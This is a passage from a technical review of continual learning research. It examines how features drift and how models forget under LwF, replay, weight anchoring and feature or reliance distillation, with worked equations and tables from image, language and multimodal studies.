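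Retraining the layers above a given layer comes closest to measuring feature forgetting at that layer. This method resembles a linear probe with several trainable layers in place of the linear head, so it shares the weakness of any powerful decoder, which is that it can learn some of the old task from scratch.

### Early studies of image networks

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) applied all four methods to three kinds of image network. In their main experiment, each network learned five CIFAR-10 classes (task 1) and then the other five (task 2). Freezing the earliest layers after task 1 barely affected accuracy on task 2. CKA stayed high in the early layers and fell in the late ones. Resetting the last layers restored much more of the accuracy on task 1 than resetting the first layers did. Retraining only the last few layers after task 2 brought accuracy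 on task 1 almost back to its original level.

They also trained a linear classifier on the activations of all the layers together. The table gives accuracy on task 1 in percent.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task 2 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After task 2, old head | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| After task 2, new linear classifier | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Untrained network, new linear classifier | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

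After task 2, the classifier relied less on the last layers and more on earlier ones. Much of the information needed for task 1 was evidently still available in layers before those that had changed most. The untrained network is a weak baseline, though, because a network trained only on task 2 would also have useful early features. The exclusion test by Hess and colleagues shows how much of a probe's score such features can explain.

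To see what replaced the old features, Ramasesh and colleagues found the few directions along which a layer's features varied most for each task. If the columns of $V$ and $U$ are the top $k$ directions for two sets of features, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert V^{\top}U\rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 when they span the same subspace and 0 when the subspaces are at right angles. In the late layers, training on task 2 moved the task 1 images into nearly the same subspace as the task 2 images.

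Replay and two methods that penalise changes to important weights all kept the late layers more stable. With replay, the two tasks occupied more separate subspaces in the last layers, while with the weight penalties they continued to share directions. Methods with similar CKA scores can therefore arrange old and new information differently. The study did not test distillation.

In *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?* (2020), Murata, Toyota and Ohara trained networks on five tasks of two classes each, using several methods that included LwF. They then fixed the layers up to a chosen point, gave the layers above it new random weights and retrained those layers on all the data. If the resulting network performed worse than one given ordinary joint training, the fixed layers had failed to keep or learn something useful.

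On handwritten digits, the shortfall appeared only at the output. On photographs of house numbers it began at the fourth of six measuring points, and on CIFAR-10 at the second. The shortfall grew with depth on both of these datasets, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that early layers can also lose useful features. Murata and colleagues suggest that the damage reaches earlier layers when tasks are harder.

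LwF reduced the shortfall at the fifth point, just before the output, but didn't prevent forgetting at the output itself. Replay did better at both. At the shallowest affected layers, all the methods performed about the same, including training with no protection. The comparison between LwF and replay isn't even, because these were class-incremental tests, where LwF usually struggles, and the replay runs on CIFAR-10 stored up to 512 images per class. The experiment still supports the view that output matching can protect deep features even when the final predictions fail.

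On CIFAR-10, the middle-layer features of most protected networks suited the first task better than some later tasks. Murata and colleagues concluded that preserving old features in these layers had hindered the learning of new ones.

### Drift under LwF, replay and weight anchoring

In animals, the brain activity that a familiar stimulus evokes can change over weeks while behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) asked whether artificial networks drift in a similar way, and whether the amount of drift depends on how a network avoids forgetting.

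They trained an 18-layer ResNet from random weights on 20 successive tasks, each with five ImageNet classes. After every task, they passed the same held-out images from the first task through the network and recorded the activations at four stages, from early to late. They trained ten networks for each method. For an image $x$, they compared the activation vectors $r_i(x)$ and $r_j(x)$ after tasks $i$ and $j$:

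$$\cos(x;i,j) = \frac{r_i(x)\cdot r_j(x)}{\lVert r_i(x)\rVert\,\lVert r_j(x)\rVert}$$

Averaging the cosine over the images gives the similarity between two versions of the network. Unlike CKA, this measure changes when the vectors rotate. If the same rotation turns every vector by 60 degrees, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5, while CKA stays at 1.

Plain training learned each new task but quickly forgot the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) anchors each weight according to its estimated importance to old tasks. At the strong setting used here, the network's features hardly changed and it learned later tasks poorly.

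LwF fell between these extremes. It retained old tasks better than plain training while still learning new ones, and its features drifted at an intermediate rate. One would expect this from a loss that constrains the outputs but leaves many internal changes free. However, the rate probably depends on the settings. Si and Qin gave the distillation loss a weight of 30, while Li and Hoiem mostly used 1, and a lower weight might have allowed more drift.

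Replay, with 300 stored images per class, retained the most overall, but its features for the first task's images moved steadily further from their original positions as it trained on more tasks. In the networks that both learned and drifted, later stages changed faster than earlier ones.

Under replay, the CKA score for stages 2 to 4 was between 0.87 and 0.97 from one task to the next, and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. The individual activation vectors changed substantially more. Much of the drift therefore moved the images' features together and roughly preserved their similarities, which a loss like Co2L's would also permit.

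The first stage was an exception to the pattern of stable early layers. Its CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring tasks, and the score varied widely between networks. Since replay still kept accuracy on old tasks high, a low score at this stage did not mean that later layers had lost the information they needed.

Si and Qin also found that features can change while behaviour stays stable, in a recurrent network trained on 18 simple tasks modelled on laboratory tests of memory and decision-making. With replay, accuracy on almost every old task stayed at 95% or above, but the correlation between the network's activity on the same trials at the beginning and end of training fell to 0.59. Each unit's average activity was more stable than the timing of its activity within a trial. EWC and LwF worked too poorly in this network for a useful comparison.

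### What happened when replay also anchored the features

The comparison between methods can't show whether limiting drift harms new learning, because the methods differ in too many ways. Si and Qin therefore added a feature loss to replay and varied its strength. They saved the activations of the first task's images at stages 3 and 4, then trained on

$$L = L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda_a\,\mathrm{mean}_{x,\ell}\left[\frac{\lVert r^{(\ell)}(x)-r_1^{(\ell)}(x)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}_{x}\lVert r_1^{(\ell)}(x)\rVert^2}\right]$$

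where $\ell$ is the stage, $r_1$ the saved activations and $\lambda_a$ the strength of the anchor. This is representation-level distillation on old images, with the network from the end of task 1 as a permanent teacher.

As the anchor grew stronger, the features drifted less and accuracy on the first task remained stable, but accuracy on new tasks fell. Si and Qin measured new-task accuracy as the best validation accuracy on each task while the network was learning it, so the fall reflects weaker learning rather than later forgetting.

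This is direct evidence that holding late features in place can have a drawback. It also shows that drift does not always need correcting, since the unanchored network had kept the old task without the extra loss. But the anchor had little room to help because replay already protected the first task. Si and Qin also did not test whether the anchor preserved information that the old labels never required.

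The drawback may also be specific to this strict form of matching. If every activation vector turned by 60 degrees and kept its length, the bracketed term would average 1, the same as if the network had set every activation to zero, even though only setting them to zero would erase information. CaSSLe's predictor and relational losses allow the rotation, and Si and Qin acknowledge that another kind of anchor might limit drift with a smaller drawback.

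Si and Qin's comparison is also limited because the network was given the task label for each test image, and class-incremental training could produce different drift. They did not match the methods for retention, new learning or how far the weights moved, and they kept the tasks in the same order. They therefore describe the differences as qualitative and do not rank the methods. The anchoring experiment avoids some of these limits, but the anchor changes the whole optimisation problem, so the result doesn't prove that drift itself helps a network learn.

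### When drift does predict forgetting

Drift can be a good warning sign of forgetting when training does nothing to protect a model's earlier abilities. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP on satellite images or photographs of pets, with no loss to preserve its other abilities. For each of 48 runs, Xia used CKA to compare the final model with the original on a few hundred images from the new task. The rank correlation between CKA and the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy that CLIP retained was 0.96. It was just as high when Xia measured CKA after the first of six passes through the data, and it was 0.92 using only the first four of the 12 blocks.

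The learning rate probably explains much of this relationship. Higher rates generally caused both more drift and more forgetting, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. Replay also trains later layers to adjust when earlier features move, but nothing in Xia's training kept the image vectors aligned with CLIP's text vectors.

The location of the updates mattered as well as their size. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole image encoder at a lower one. After training on the satellite images, the model with only its last block trained retained 83.8% of CLIP's original CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the model with its whole encoder trained.

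### Early layers in language and vision-language models

The change that makes a language model fail an old task can begin in the layers near the input. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When the model then learned about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

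Zheng and colleagues found that the model still held most of its knowledge about the first group after the second task. When they retrained it on questions about half of that group, it answered 96% of the questions about the other half correctly. The main direction of variation in the features had shifted first in the bottom layers and then in the layers above. Freezing the input embeddings and the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

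The best number of layers to freeze depended on what the model had to learn. On a test of updating facts in a Llama 3 model, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, while freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

These results are consistent with those of Ramasesh and colleagues. Both the image networks and the biography model learned the new task well with their earliest layers frozen. Under ordinary training, the image networks' early layers stayed stable, probably because the same edge and texture features served both tasks well, and the networks forgot task 1 through changes in their late layers. Ordinary training did change the biography model's layers near the input, perhaps because its new task contained new names and facts.

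In vision-language models, different layers also matter for different kinds of learning. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The rule gave arbitrary names to simple shapes, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Rostami used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model in which a connector passes image features to the language layers. Rostami trained small added modules in one region of the model at a time, then gave the model 16 examples.

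| Region with added modules | Accuracy on the new rule |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Connector | 91% |
| Early language layers | 96% |
| Middle language layers | 63% |
| Late language layers | 8% |

Guessing would give 25%. The connector and early layers were the best places to improve the use of examples, and training the late layers made it worse.

The order reversed for lasting updates to the weights. Rostami trained the model on five successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes, restricting the updates to one set of layers in each run. Updating only the late layers gave an average accuracy of 71.7% and a loss of 29.2 points on earlier groups. Updating the connector together with the early and middle layers gave 66.8% and a loss of 34.4 points. The late modules had fewer than half as many trainable weights, which may have reduced forgetting by itself. This part of the study used a single model.

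Rostami did not test distillation, but the result suggests that judging distillation by old-task accuracy alone is risky. A distillation loss on late-layer features could preserve the old answers while changes in earlier layers damage the model's ability to learn from a prompt. Updating only the late layers avoids those changes, but it still left a great deal of forgetting in the late layers, which would need separate protection.

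### Choosing which layers to distil

A layer that changes a lot is not necessarily the best place for a feature loss. The change may be harmless, as much of it seems to have been under replay, or the new task may require it. In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim and Han (2023) measured what the features lose under strict protection. Their networks learned 500 ImageNet classes and then another 500 in five steps, with 20 stored images per old class. After the first stage and at the end, they froze the features and trained a new head on all 1,000 classes.

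The table includes SS-IL, which distils outputs separately for each task, and a method that adds a whole new network at every step. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Features after 500 classes | Features after 1,000 classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 60.4 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| iCaRL (outputs) | 61.8 | 53.9 | −7.9 |
| SS-IL (outputs) | 62.5 | 63.5 | +1.0 |
| UCIR (final features) | 62.1 | 62.8 | +0.7 |
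| PODNet (several layers) | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 |
| Importance-weighted features | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| New network at each step | 60.0 | 66.9 | +6.9 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | +10.4 |

The feature losses prevented the decline seen with replay alone, but the features barely improved with 500 additional classes. The importance-weighted loss kept CKA high in every layer. Its importance weights and PODNet's pooling both constrained the features too much for new learning in this setting.

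Output matching did not reliably avoid this trade-off. SS-IL's features were almost as static as those of the feature-matching methods, while iCaRL's deteriorated. The iCaRL model may not represent output-matching methods well, since its own head finished at 17.2%, below the 31.5% for replay alone.

Kim and Han then froze the features after the first 500 classes and trained only new heads. The final accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 58.6% for PODNet and 59.0% for the importance-weighted loss. A network can therefore score well on this benchmark without continuing to learn features. A strong start doesn't fully explain the lack of progress, because when training began with just 100 classes, the importance-weighted loss improved the features only from 42.1% to 48.8%, while joint training reached 70.8%.

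Keeping the early layers fixed did much less harm. In the method that adds networks, Kim and Han shared the early layers and copied only the last block at each step. Accuracy with a new head rose from 66.9% to 68.4%, and the network needed about a third of the computation. This favours strict matching in the early layers and a looser loss in the late ones when the network starts with broad features. The looser loss could use a learned projection, which lets old information change form. The late layers may also need extra capacity for new features, because a loss cannot add capacity to a layer that is already full.

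That advice is an inference from several kinds of experiment, and it could fail when the first task is small or the new data need different early features. A direct test would apply the same distillation loss at different depths and adjust its strength until all the networks retained the old tasks equally well. Without that adjustment, a layer might seem a good place to distil only because the loss there was too weak to hinder new learning.

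## Tests that remove one modality at a time

Some models receive several kinds of input, or modalities. A model might answer a question about a scanned letter by using the image, by using text from a character-recognition program, or by guessing from the question's wording. Training on new tasks can change which of these the model relies on while its answers stay the same. A linear probe or CKA would not measure this change, because both describe the features and not how the prediction depends on each input.

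Researchers measure how much a model relies on each modality by removing one at a time. They save the model after it learns a task, mask the image in each test example and record how much the prediction changes. They do the same for the sound or the recognised text. After the model has trained on later tasks, they repeat the measurements on the same examples.

Suppose the image and the text each produce a feature that equals 1 when that input supports the correct answer and 0 when it is masked. The teacher's head applies weights $(1,1)$ to the two features, and the student's head applies weights $(2,0)$. The table gives each model's score for the correct answer.

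| Input | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 2 |
| Image masked | 1 | 0 |
| Text masked | 1 | 2 |

LwF compares the teacher and student only on complete inputs. If the image and text always agree in the training data, its loss can be zero even when the student no longer uses the text. Ignoring the text would matter if the image were blurred or missing, or if the image and text disagreed.

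### Correct answers that depend on different evidence

In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026) applied this test to language models that answer questions about images. The models learned eight question-answering datasets in turn. The first four covered scientific diagrams, everyday scenes and general knowledge, and the last four required reading text in photographs, book covers, charts and documents.

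A pilot study compared plain tuning with answer distillation. Plain tuning trained small added modules on each new dataset with no protection against forgetting. Answer distillation also matched the teacher's answer probabilities on the new data, which makes it a version of LwF for language models.

For every test example, Chen and colleagues masked each available source of evidence, such as image regions, recognised text, chart elements or the informative words in the question. They called these sources channels. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on the correct answer, the sensitivity to channel $m$ and its share of the total are

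$$s_m = \max\big(0,\ \ell_{\text{without } m} - \ell_{\text{complete}}\big), \qquad q_m = \frac{s_m}{\sum_n s_n}$$

If masking the text raises the loss by 3 and masking the image raises it by 1, the model's profile is 75% text and 25% image. The study then compared the model just after it learned a dataset with the model at each later stage, using three measures:

- Answer forgetting is the drop in accuracy on the old dataset.
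- Evidence drift is the sum of the absolute changes in the profile, averaged over examples.
- The flip rate is the share of examples, among those that both versions answer correctly, whose most important channel has changed.

If the profile went from 75% text and 25% image to the reverse, the drift would be 1 and the example would count as a flip. Because the profile contains only proportions, it would not change if the model became ten times less sensitive to both channels. When all the sensitivities are close to zero, small fluctuations can change the proportions greatly.

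Chen and colleagues divided each old test set into slices, such as easy, rare or compositional questions. They defined the hidden-drift region as the slices where accuracy fell by at most 2% but drift was at least 0.20. Answer distillation cut the average accuracy drop from 2.72% to 1.57%, but 66.3% of its slices were in the hidden-drift region, compared with 14.4% for plain tuning.

### How the accuracy condition affects the comparison

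A slice can enter the hidden-drift region only if its accuracy holds up, so a method that preserves answers moves slices into the region even when it has no effect on drift. This could explain why hidden drift appears more than four times as common with output matching in the pilot figures.

Suppose 100 slices each have a drift of 0.30 under both methods. If accuracy holds up in 15 slices under plain tuning and 65 under distillation, the region contains 15% of slices for plain tuning and 65% for distillation, even though drift is the same. The 2% limit also lies between the two methods' average accuracy drops, so a small improvement in accuracy could have moved many slices across it.

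A fairer comparison would measure what share of the slices with small accuracy drops had drifted. In a later analysis, Chen and colleagues report this share for answer distillation (64.7%) but not for plain tuning. Their appendix gives average drift for both methods, but over all the old examples, regardless of accuracy. It measures drift by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between profiles.

| | Plain tuning | Answer distillation |
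|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 48.51 | 50.88 |
| Average forgetting | 18.58 | 16.45 |
| Evidence drift, all examples | 0.291 | 0.250 |
| Flips among preserved answers | 42.0% | 36.1% |
| Hidden-forgetting rate | 61.5% | 52.9% |

Answer distillation reduced drift by 14%, and it also reduced drift when the datasets came in reverse or random order. Flips were less common under distillation whether the answers were easy or hard to guess from the question alone. The hidden-forgetting rate, which keeps the accuracy condition, was also lower under distillation, the opposite of the pilot result. In one small exception, reported in the appendix, 26.0% of the preserved answers on visual reasoning questions came to depend mainly on the question's wording under distillation, compared with 24.9% under plain tuning.

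The accuracy figures in the pilot and the appendix are hard to reconcile. Eight stages give 28 pairs of an old stage and a later one, seven of which involve the final model. If accuracy under plain tuning fell by 18.58 points in those seven pairs and not at all in the others, the average drop would be 4.6 points, well above the pilot's 2.72. The settings may have differed, or accuracy on old stages may have often risen between stages. The appendix also includes several paragraphs about an unrelated method, another reason to be cautious about the details.

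The appendix supports a more modest claim than the pilot does. Answer distillation reduced evidence drift only slightly, and over a third of the answers that stayed correct came to depend mainly on a different channel.

### A loss that matches reliance

To reduce this drift, Chen and colleagues propose reliance-constrained continual learning, or RCL. During training, it masks each channel of a new-task example and measures how much the model's output changes:

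$$\Delta_m = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{complete}}\,\|\,p_{\text{without } m}\big) + \max\big(0,\ \ell_{\text{without } m} - \ell_{\text{complete}}\big)$$

The KL term is an average over the words of the answer. A softmax turns the sensitivities into a reliance profile, and the loss compares the teacher's profile $r$ with the student's profile $r'$:

$$r_m = \frac{\exp(\Delta_m/0.5)}{\sum_n\exp(\Delta_n/0.5)}, \qquad L_{\text{rel}} = w\,\mathrm{JSD}(r, r')$$

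If the sensitivities are 1.5 for text and 0.5 for the image, the profile is 0.88 and 0.12. The weight $w$ is higher when the teacher is confident and its output changes clearly under masking. RCL, which stores no old examples, adds this loss to the ordinary loss on the new answers, an output distillation loss and a small penalty on changes to the trained modules.

The reliance loss uses outputs, not features, on inputs with parts missing, where LwF imposes no constraint. In the example, the teacher, with weights $(1,1)$, depends equally on the image and the text, while the student, with weights $(2,0)$, depends only on the image, so the loss would be above zero.

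The ablation used the same eight datasets and a model with seven billion parameters.

| | Accuracy | Evidence drift | Flips | Hidden-forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RCL | 64.06 | 0.106 | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Without the reliance loss | 61.72 | 0.184 | 25.9% | 30.4% |
| Without output distillation | 62.24 | 0.125 | 17.9% | 17.2% |
| Random masks | 62.34 | 0.153 | 22.0% | 24.8% |
| Matching reliance on the image only | 62.87 | 0.141 | 20.8% | 21.6% |

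Removing the reliance loss increased drift by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. RCL trains the model to minimise nearly the same quantity as drift, so the increase in drift is expected and the drop in accuracy is more informative. Output distillation improved accuracy and reduced drift, which fits the appendix figures better than the pilot's.

The ablation leaves most of RCL's 13-point lead over answer distillation unexplained. Without the reliance loss, RCL consists of the task loss, output distillation and the small penalty on the modules, which makes it almost the same as answer distillation. Yet this version reached 61.72% accuracy, while answer distillation reached 50.88%. The penalty is an unlikely cause, because removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by only half a point. About 11 of the 13 points therefore come from some other difference, perhaps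 in how strongly each version weights the distillation loss. The 2.3 points lost in the ablation are a better estimate of what matching reliance adds than the full 13-point lead.

Another test used changes that RCL does not train on directly. Harmless edits, such as mild image noise or a paraphrased question, lowered RCL's accuracy by 3.1 points and answer distillation's by 4.9. Masking evidence needed for the answer lowered RCL's accuracy by 18.2 points and answer distillation's by 12.9. RCL's answers seem to depend more on relevant evidence and less on incidental details, although RCL also started with higher accuracy and so had more to lose. RCL took 1.56 times as long to train as plain tuning and adds no overhead when the model is in use.

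### The contribution of each modality

A profile of proportions doesn't show whether two modalities work separately or only in combination. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Modality Contribution Drift in Multimodal Continual Learning*, use a measure that does. For a video clip with sound, they run the model on all four combinations of inputs: both modalities, sound alone, pictures alone and neither. To remove a modality, they replace its features with zeros just before the model combines the two. For each combination $S$, they compute the log-odds of the correct class $y$:

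$$B(S) = z_y(S) - \ln\sum_{k\ne y}\exp\big(z_k(S)\big)$$

A modality's contribution is the amount it adds to the log-odds on its own. The interaction is whatever the two add together beyond their separate contributions:

$$C_{\text{sound}} = B(\text{sound}) - B(\text{neither}), \qquad C_{\text{pictures}} = B(\text{pictures}) - B(\text{neither})$$

$$C_{\text{both}} = B(\text{both}) - B(\text{sound}) - B(\text{pictures}) + B(\text{neither})$$

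Take one clip, and suppose the model gives these log-odds before and after it trains on later tasks:

| | Neither | Sound | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| After | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The contributions follow from the formulas:

| | Sound | Pictures | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on the complete clip both before and after the update, so output distillation on complete clips would have nothing to correct. But the prediction used to depend mostly on the pictures and now depends mostly on the sound.

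Zhang and colleagues' drift score combines the change in the size of the contributions with the change in their proportions. The size is the sum of the contributions' absolute values, which is 5 both times. The proportions go from $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ to $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, a total change of 1.2. Multiplying this by the smaller of the two sizes gives a score of 6. The log-odds always use the classes that were in the head when the model learned class $y$, so adding new classes later does not by itself count as drift.

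The first tests used iCaRL, which combines replay with output distillation, on two datasets. AVE contains clips of 28 kinds of event, which were split into four groups of seven for the tests. UESTC-MMEA-CL contains everyday activities recorded by two motion sensors and a camera showing the wearer's viewpoint, split into eight groups of four.

| | Drift on AVE | Drift on UESTC-MMEA-CL |
|---|---|---|
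| Fine-tuning with no protection | 0.813 | 0.487 |
| iCaRL | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| LwF | 0.842 | 0.513 |

iCaRL's drift was only 4% to 5% below that of fine-tuning, and LwF's was slightly above it. All these differences are smaller than the standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report for iCaRL and LwF across random seeds. The methods differed far more in accuracy. Pian, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-Visual Class-Incremental Learning*, had tested all three on AVE with the same group sizes, and average accuracy was 42.4% for fine-tuning, 58.1% for LwF and 65.9% for iCaRL. Output distillation can evidently prevent a good deal of forgetting without making the contributions of the modalities noticeably more stable.

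### Stable features with changing contributions

Losses on the representation could be expected to do better. Zhang and colleagues tested two that keep sound and picture features aligned.

One comes from AV-CIL, the method that Pian and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let $a_i$ be the sound features of clip $i$ and $v_i$ its picture features. Within a batch, the loss trains the model to pick out the pictures that belong with each sound:

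$$L_{\text{instance}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(a_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

A second term treats all clips of the same class as matches. Neither term involves the teacher, so sound and picture features can both move as long as they stay aligned with each other. AV-CIL uses the teacher elsewhere, matching its outputs and, on stored clips, its attention maps, which show the parts of the video most relevant to the sound.

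On AVE, average accuracy was 62.2% without the alignment terms or the attention loss. Adding the instance term alone raised it to 68.4%, the class term alone to 63.8%, and the attention loss alone to 63.5%. Adding all three raised it to 74.0%. The large networks that extract audio and visual features stayed frozen, so continual training changed only the layers that combine and classify the features.

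The other loss, CrossSDC, comes from *Continual Audio-Visual Sound Separation* (Pian, Nan and colleagues, 2024), which developed it for a model that uses video to separate one instrument's sound from a mixture. CrossSDC extends the alignment loss by letting the teacher supply either side of a pair for stored clips. The student's sound features then have to match the teacher's picture features as well as the student's own, which limits how far the student's sound and picture features can move together.

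Zhang and colleagues added each loss to iCaRL and measured representation drift as one minus CKA. Both losses cut representation drift by 59% to 70%, but they reduced contribution drift much less.

| Added to iCaRL | AVE: forgetting | AVE: contribution drift | UESTC: forgetting | UESTC: contribution drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.6 | 0.779 | 22.9 | 0.464 |
| AV-CIL's alignment | 19.2 | 0.625 | 20.1 | 0.431 |
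| CrossSDC | 22.5 | 0.699 | 19.2 | 0.419 |

The reductions in contribution drift were between 7% and 20%. A proposition explains why stable features need not produce stable contributions. Let $u(S)$ be the features when only the modalities in $S$ are present, and let $g$ be the decision map, the part of the model that turns features into log-odds. For any modality or combination $T$,

$$|\text{change in } C_T| \le \sum_{S\subseteq T}\big(L\,\Delta_u(S) + \Delta_g(S)\big)$$

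Here $\Delta_u(S)$ is how far the features moved, $L$ is a limit on how steeply the new decision map responds to them, and $\Delta_g(S)$ is how much the map's output changed for the old features. If the features don't move, every $\Delta_u$ is zero, but the $\Delta_g$ terms remain.

The proof includes a case where the model forgets even though its features stay the same. Let the sound and picture features both be 1, and let the weights for the correct class change from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-2)$. The log-odds fall from 2 to −1, and the prediction becomes wrong. A loss on the features would be zero in this case. It would also be zero if the weights changed from $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$, which leaves the prediction correct.

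Freezing the old head, as UCIR does, would rule out these two examples, because both change only the head's weights. But the sum in the bound covers every combination of modalities, including those with one missing. Even with a frozen head, a feature loss that uses only complete inputs does not prevent the model's response from changing when a modality is missing.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the proposition. A 60% fall in one minus CKA and a 10% fall in contribution drift are on different scales, so the percentages can't be compared directly. CKA also ignores rotations, which can disrupt an old head's predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured the features before the model combined the modalities, so all later layers count as part of the decision map. Neither loss fixes the features as strictly as the Less-Forget or PODNet loss does, so it is still unknown how much contribution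 drift would remain under strict feature matching.

### Penalising changes in contribution

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CMCDR, computes the contributions in the teacher and the student and penalises differences in their raw values and proportions. If the learner stores old examples, CMCDR compares the contributions towards each stored example's own class. Otherwise, it uses new-task examples and compares the contributions towards every old class, much as LwF records old-class probabilities for new images.

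On six benchmarks in classification and question answering, adding CMCDR to a range of existing methods raised average accuracy by 0.88 to 7.66 points and reduced forgetting by 0.85 to 11.55 points in every case.

CMCDR runs the model on many more inputs than ordinary distillation does, which might account for the gain. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tested other losses on the same combinations of modalities. One matched the old-class probabilities for each combination, and another matched the log-odds for each combination minus the log-odds with no modality present. The table gives results on AVE.

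| Matched on every combination | iCaRL: accuracy | iCaRL: forgetting | LwF: accuracy | LwF: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 64.2 | 25.6 | 56.6 | 35.1 |
| Probabilities | 66.7 | 23.6 | 57.9 | 33.8 |
| Log-odds | 70.1 | 18.9 | 59.5 | 28.4 |
| Contributions (CMCDR) | 71.9 | 17.4 | 60.6 | 26.4 |

If the student matched the teacher's old-class probabilities exactly on every combination, the contributions would match too. The advantage of CMCDR must therefore come from how the losses treat imperfect matches. The log-odds contain the same information as the contributions, and matching the log-odds gave iCaRL 5.9 of the 7.7 points that it gained with CMCDR. A likely reason is saturation, which weakens the signal from the KL divergence when a model is confident. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 8 for the probability loss, and 2 worked best, but they did not try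 matching the raw logits on every combination.

The log-odds loss and CMCDR use only the model's outputs, yet they preserved old knowledge better here than the two representation losses did when each was added to iCaRL. Output matching can preserve more old knowledge than LwF does if it covers inputs with missing modalities and measures differences on a scale that does not saturate.

*Modality-Inconsistent Continual Learning of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Pian, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also matches outputs on inputs with missing modalities. Its model learns image, audio and video tasks at different stages, and the student matches the teacher's responses to text-only instructions. All the modalities share one language model, so keeping its responses stable should help it keep handling the modalities it learned earlier.

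CMCDR's computation grows quickly with the number of modalities, because $M$ modalities have $2^M$ combinations. On UESTC-MMEA-CL, it lengthened training by 34% to 36% with two modalities and by 48% to 53% with three. Applying it to only a quarter of the examples on AVE cut the extra training time for iCaRL from 51% to 17% and still gave an accuracy of 70.5%.

### When a change of reliance does harm

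Zhang and colleagues prove that small changes in contribution can't by themselves make the model prefer another old class. In the worked example with log-odds of 4, the correct class stays ahead of the other old classes as long as the absolute changes in the contributions add up to less than 4 and the log-odds with no modality present stay the same. Larger changes make an error possible but not certain. The example's absolute changes added up to 6, but the prediction stayed correct because the changes cancelled out.

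Contribution drift and forgetting tended to occur together. On AVE, Zhang and colleagues grouped old classes whose total support from the two modalities had changed by similar amounts. Within these groups, forgetting was higher for the classes with more contribution drift, by 10.7 points under iCaRL and 12.0 points under LwF. This is a correlation, and each group covered a wide range of changes in total support, so some other change in the model could have caused both.

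Less drift did not always mean less forgetting. CMCDR lowered drift for all 21 old classes on AVE, but forgetting increased for two of them under iCaRL and one under LwF. For one of these classes, drift fell from 0.391 to 0.180 while forgetting rose from 17.0 to 22.0 points. Adding CrossSDC to iCaRL with CMCDR cut average drift from 0.389 to 0.214, but forgetting rose from 17.4 to 20.0 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when old and new tasks use the modalities in similar ways, the penalty blocks some changes that would improve predictions on old tasks.

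Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2.0 on AVE also lowered accuracy on new tasks, from 76.9% to 74.6% with iCaRL and from 67.4% to 64.6% with LwF. Feature losses have the same kind of trade-off.

To see what the remaining drift consisted of, Chen and colleagues hand-sorted the 300 correctly answered examples with the most drift under RCL. In 27.6% of them, more than one channel supported the answer, so switching between channels was at least partly harmless. In 7.6%, the apparent drift came from different acceptable wordings of the answer. In another 10.2%, the teacher had already been relying on a shortcut, such as guessing from the question.

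A loss that preserves reliance will preserve such shortcuts too. If the old model answered questions about documents by guessing and later training taught it to read them, RCL would penalize the change as drift. The weight $w$ filters out teachers whose predictions are uncertain or insensitive to masking, but a teacher that guesses confidently from the question's wording passes both tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preserving reliance can also preserve the old model's biases and errors.

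The tests also rely on inputs that a model may never receive in practice. A model that always receives sound and pictures together need not respond consistently when one of them is blank, so part of the measured drift may reflect changes in how it handles blanks. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the missing features with an average or with those of a fixed example instead of zeros. iCaRL's drift on AVE was 0.779 with zeros, 0.812 with the average and 0.864 with the fixed example, and CMCDR helped in all three cases. The results therefore don't depend on one kind of replacement, but all three replacements are still artificial inputs.

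Tests with realistic but conflicting evidence would separate harmful changes from harmless ones more clearly. For example, an experimenter could alter the date in a scanned letter and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Chen and colleagues cite VQA-CP, a 2018 benchmark that works on a similar principle. Its common answers differ between training and testing, so guessing from the question fails. Neither study applied such a test to its continual learners.

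## Output matching in language models

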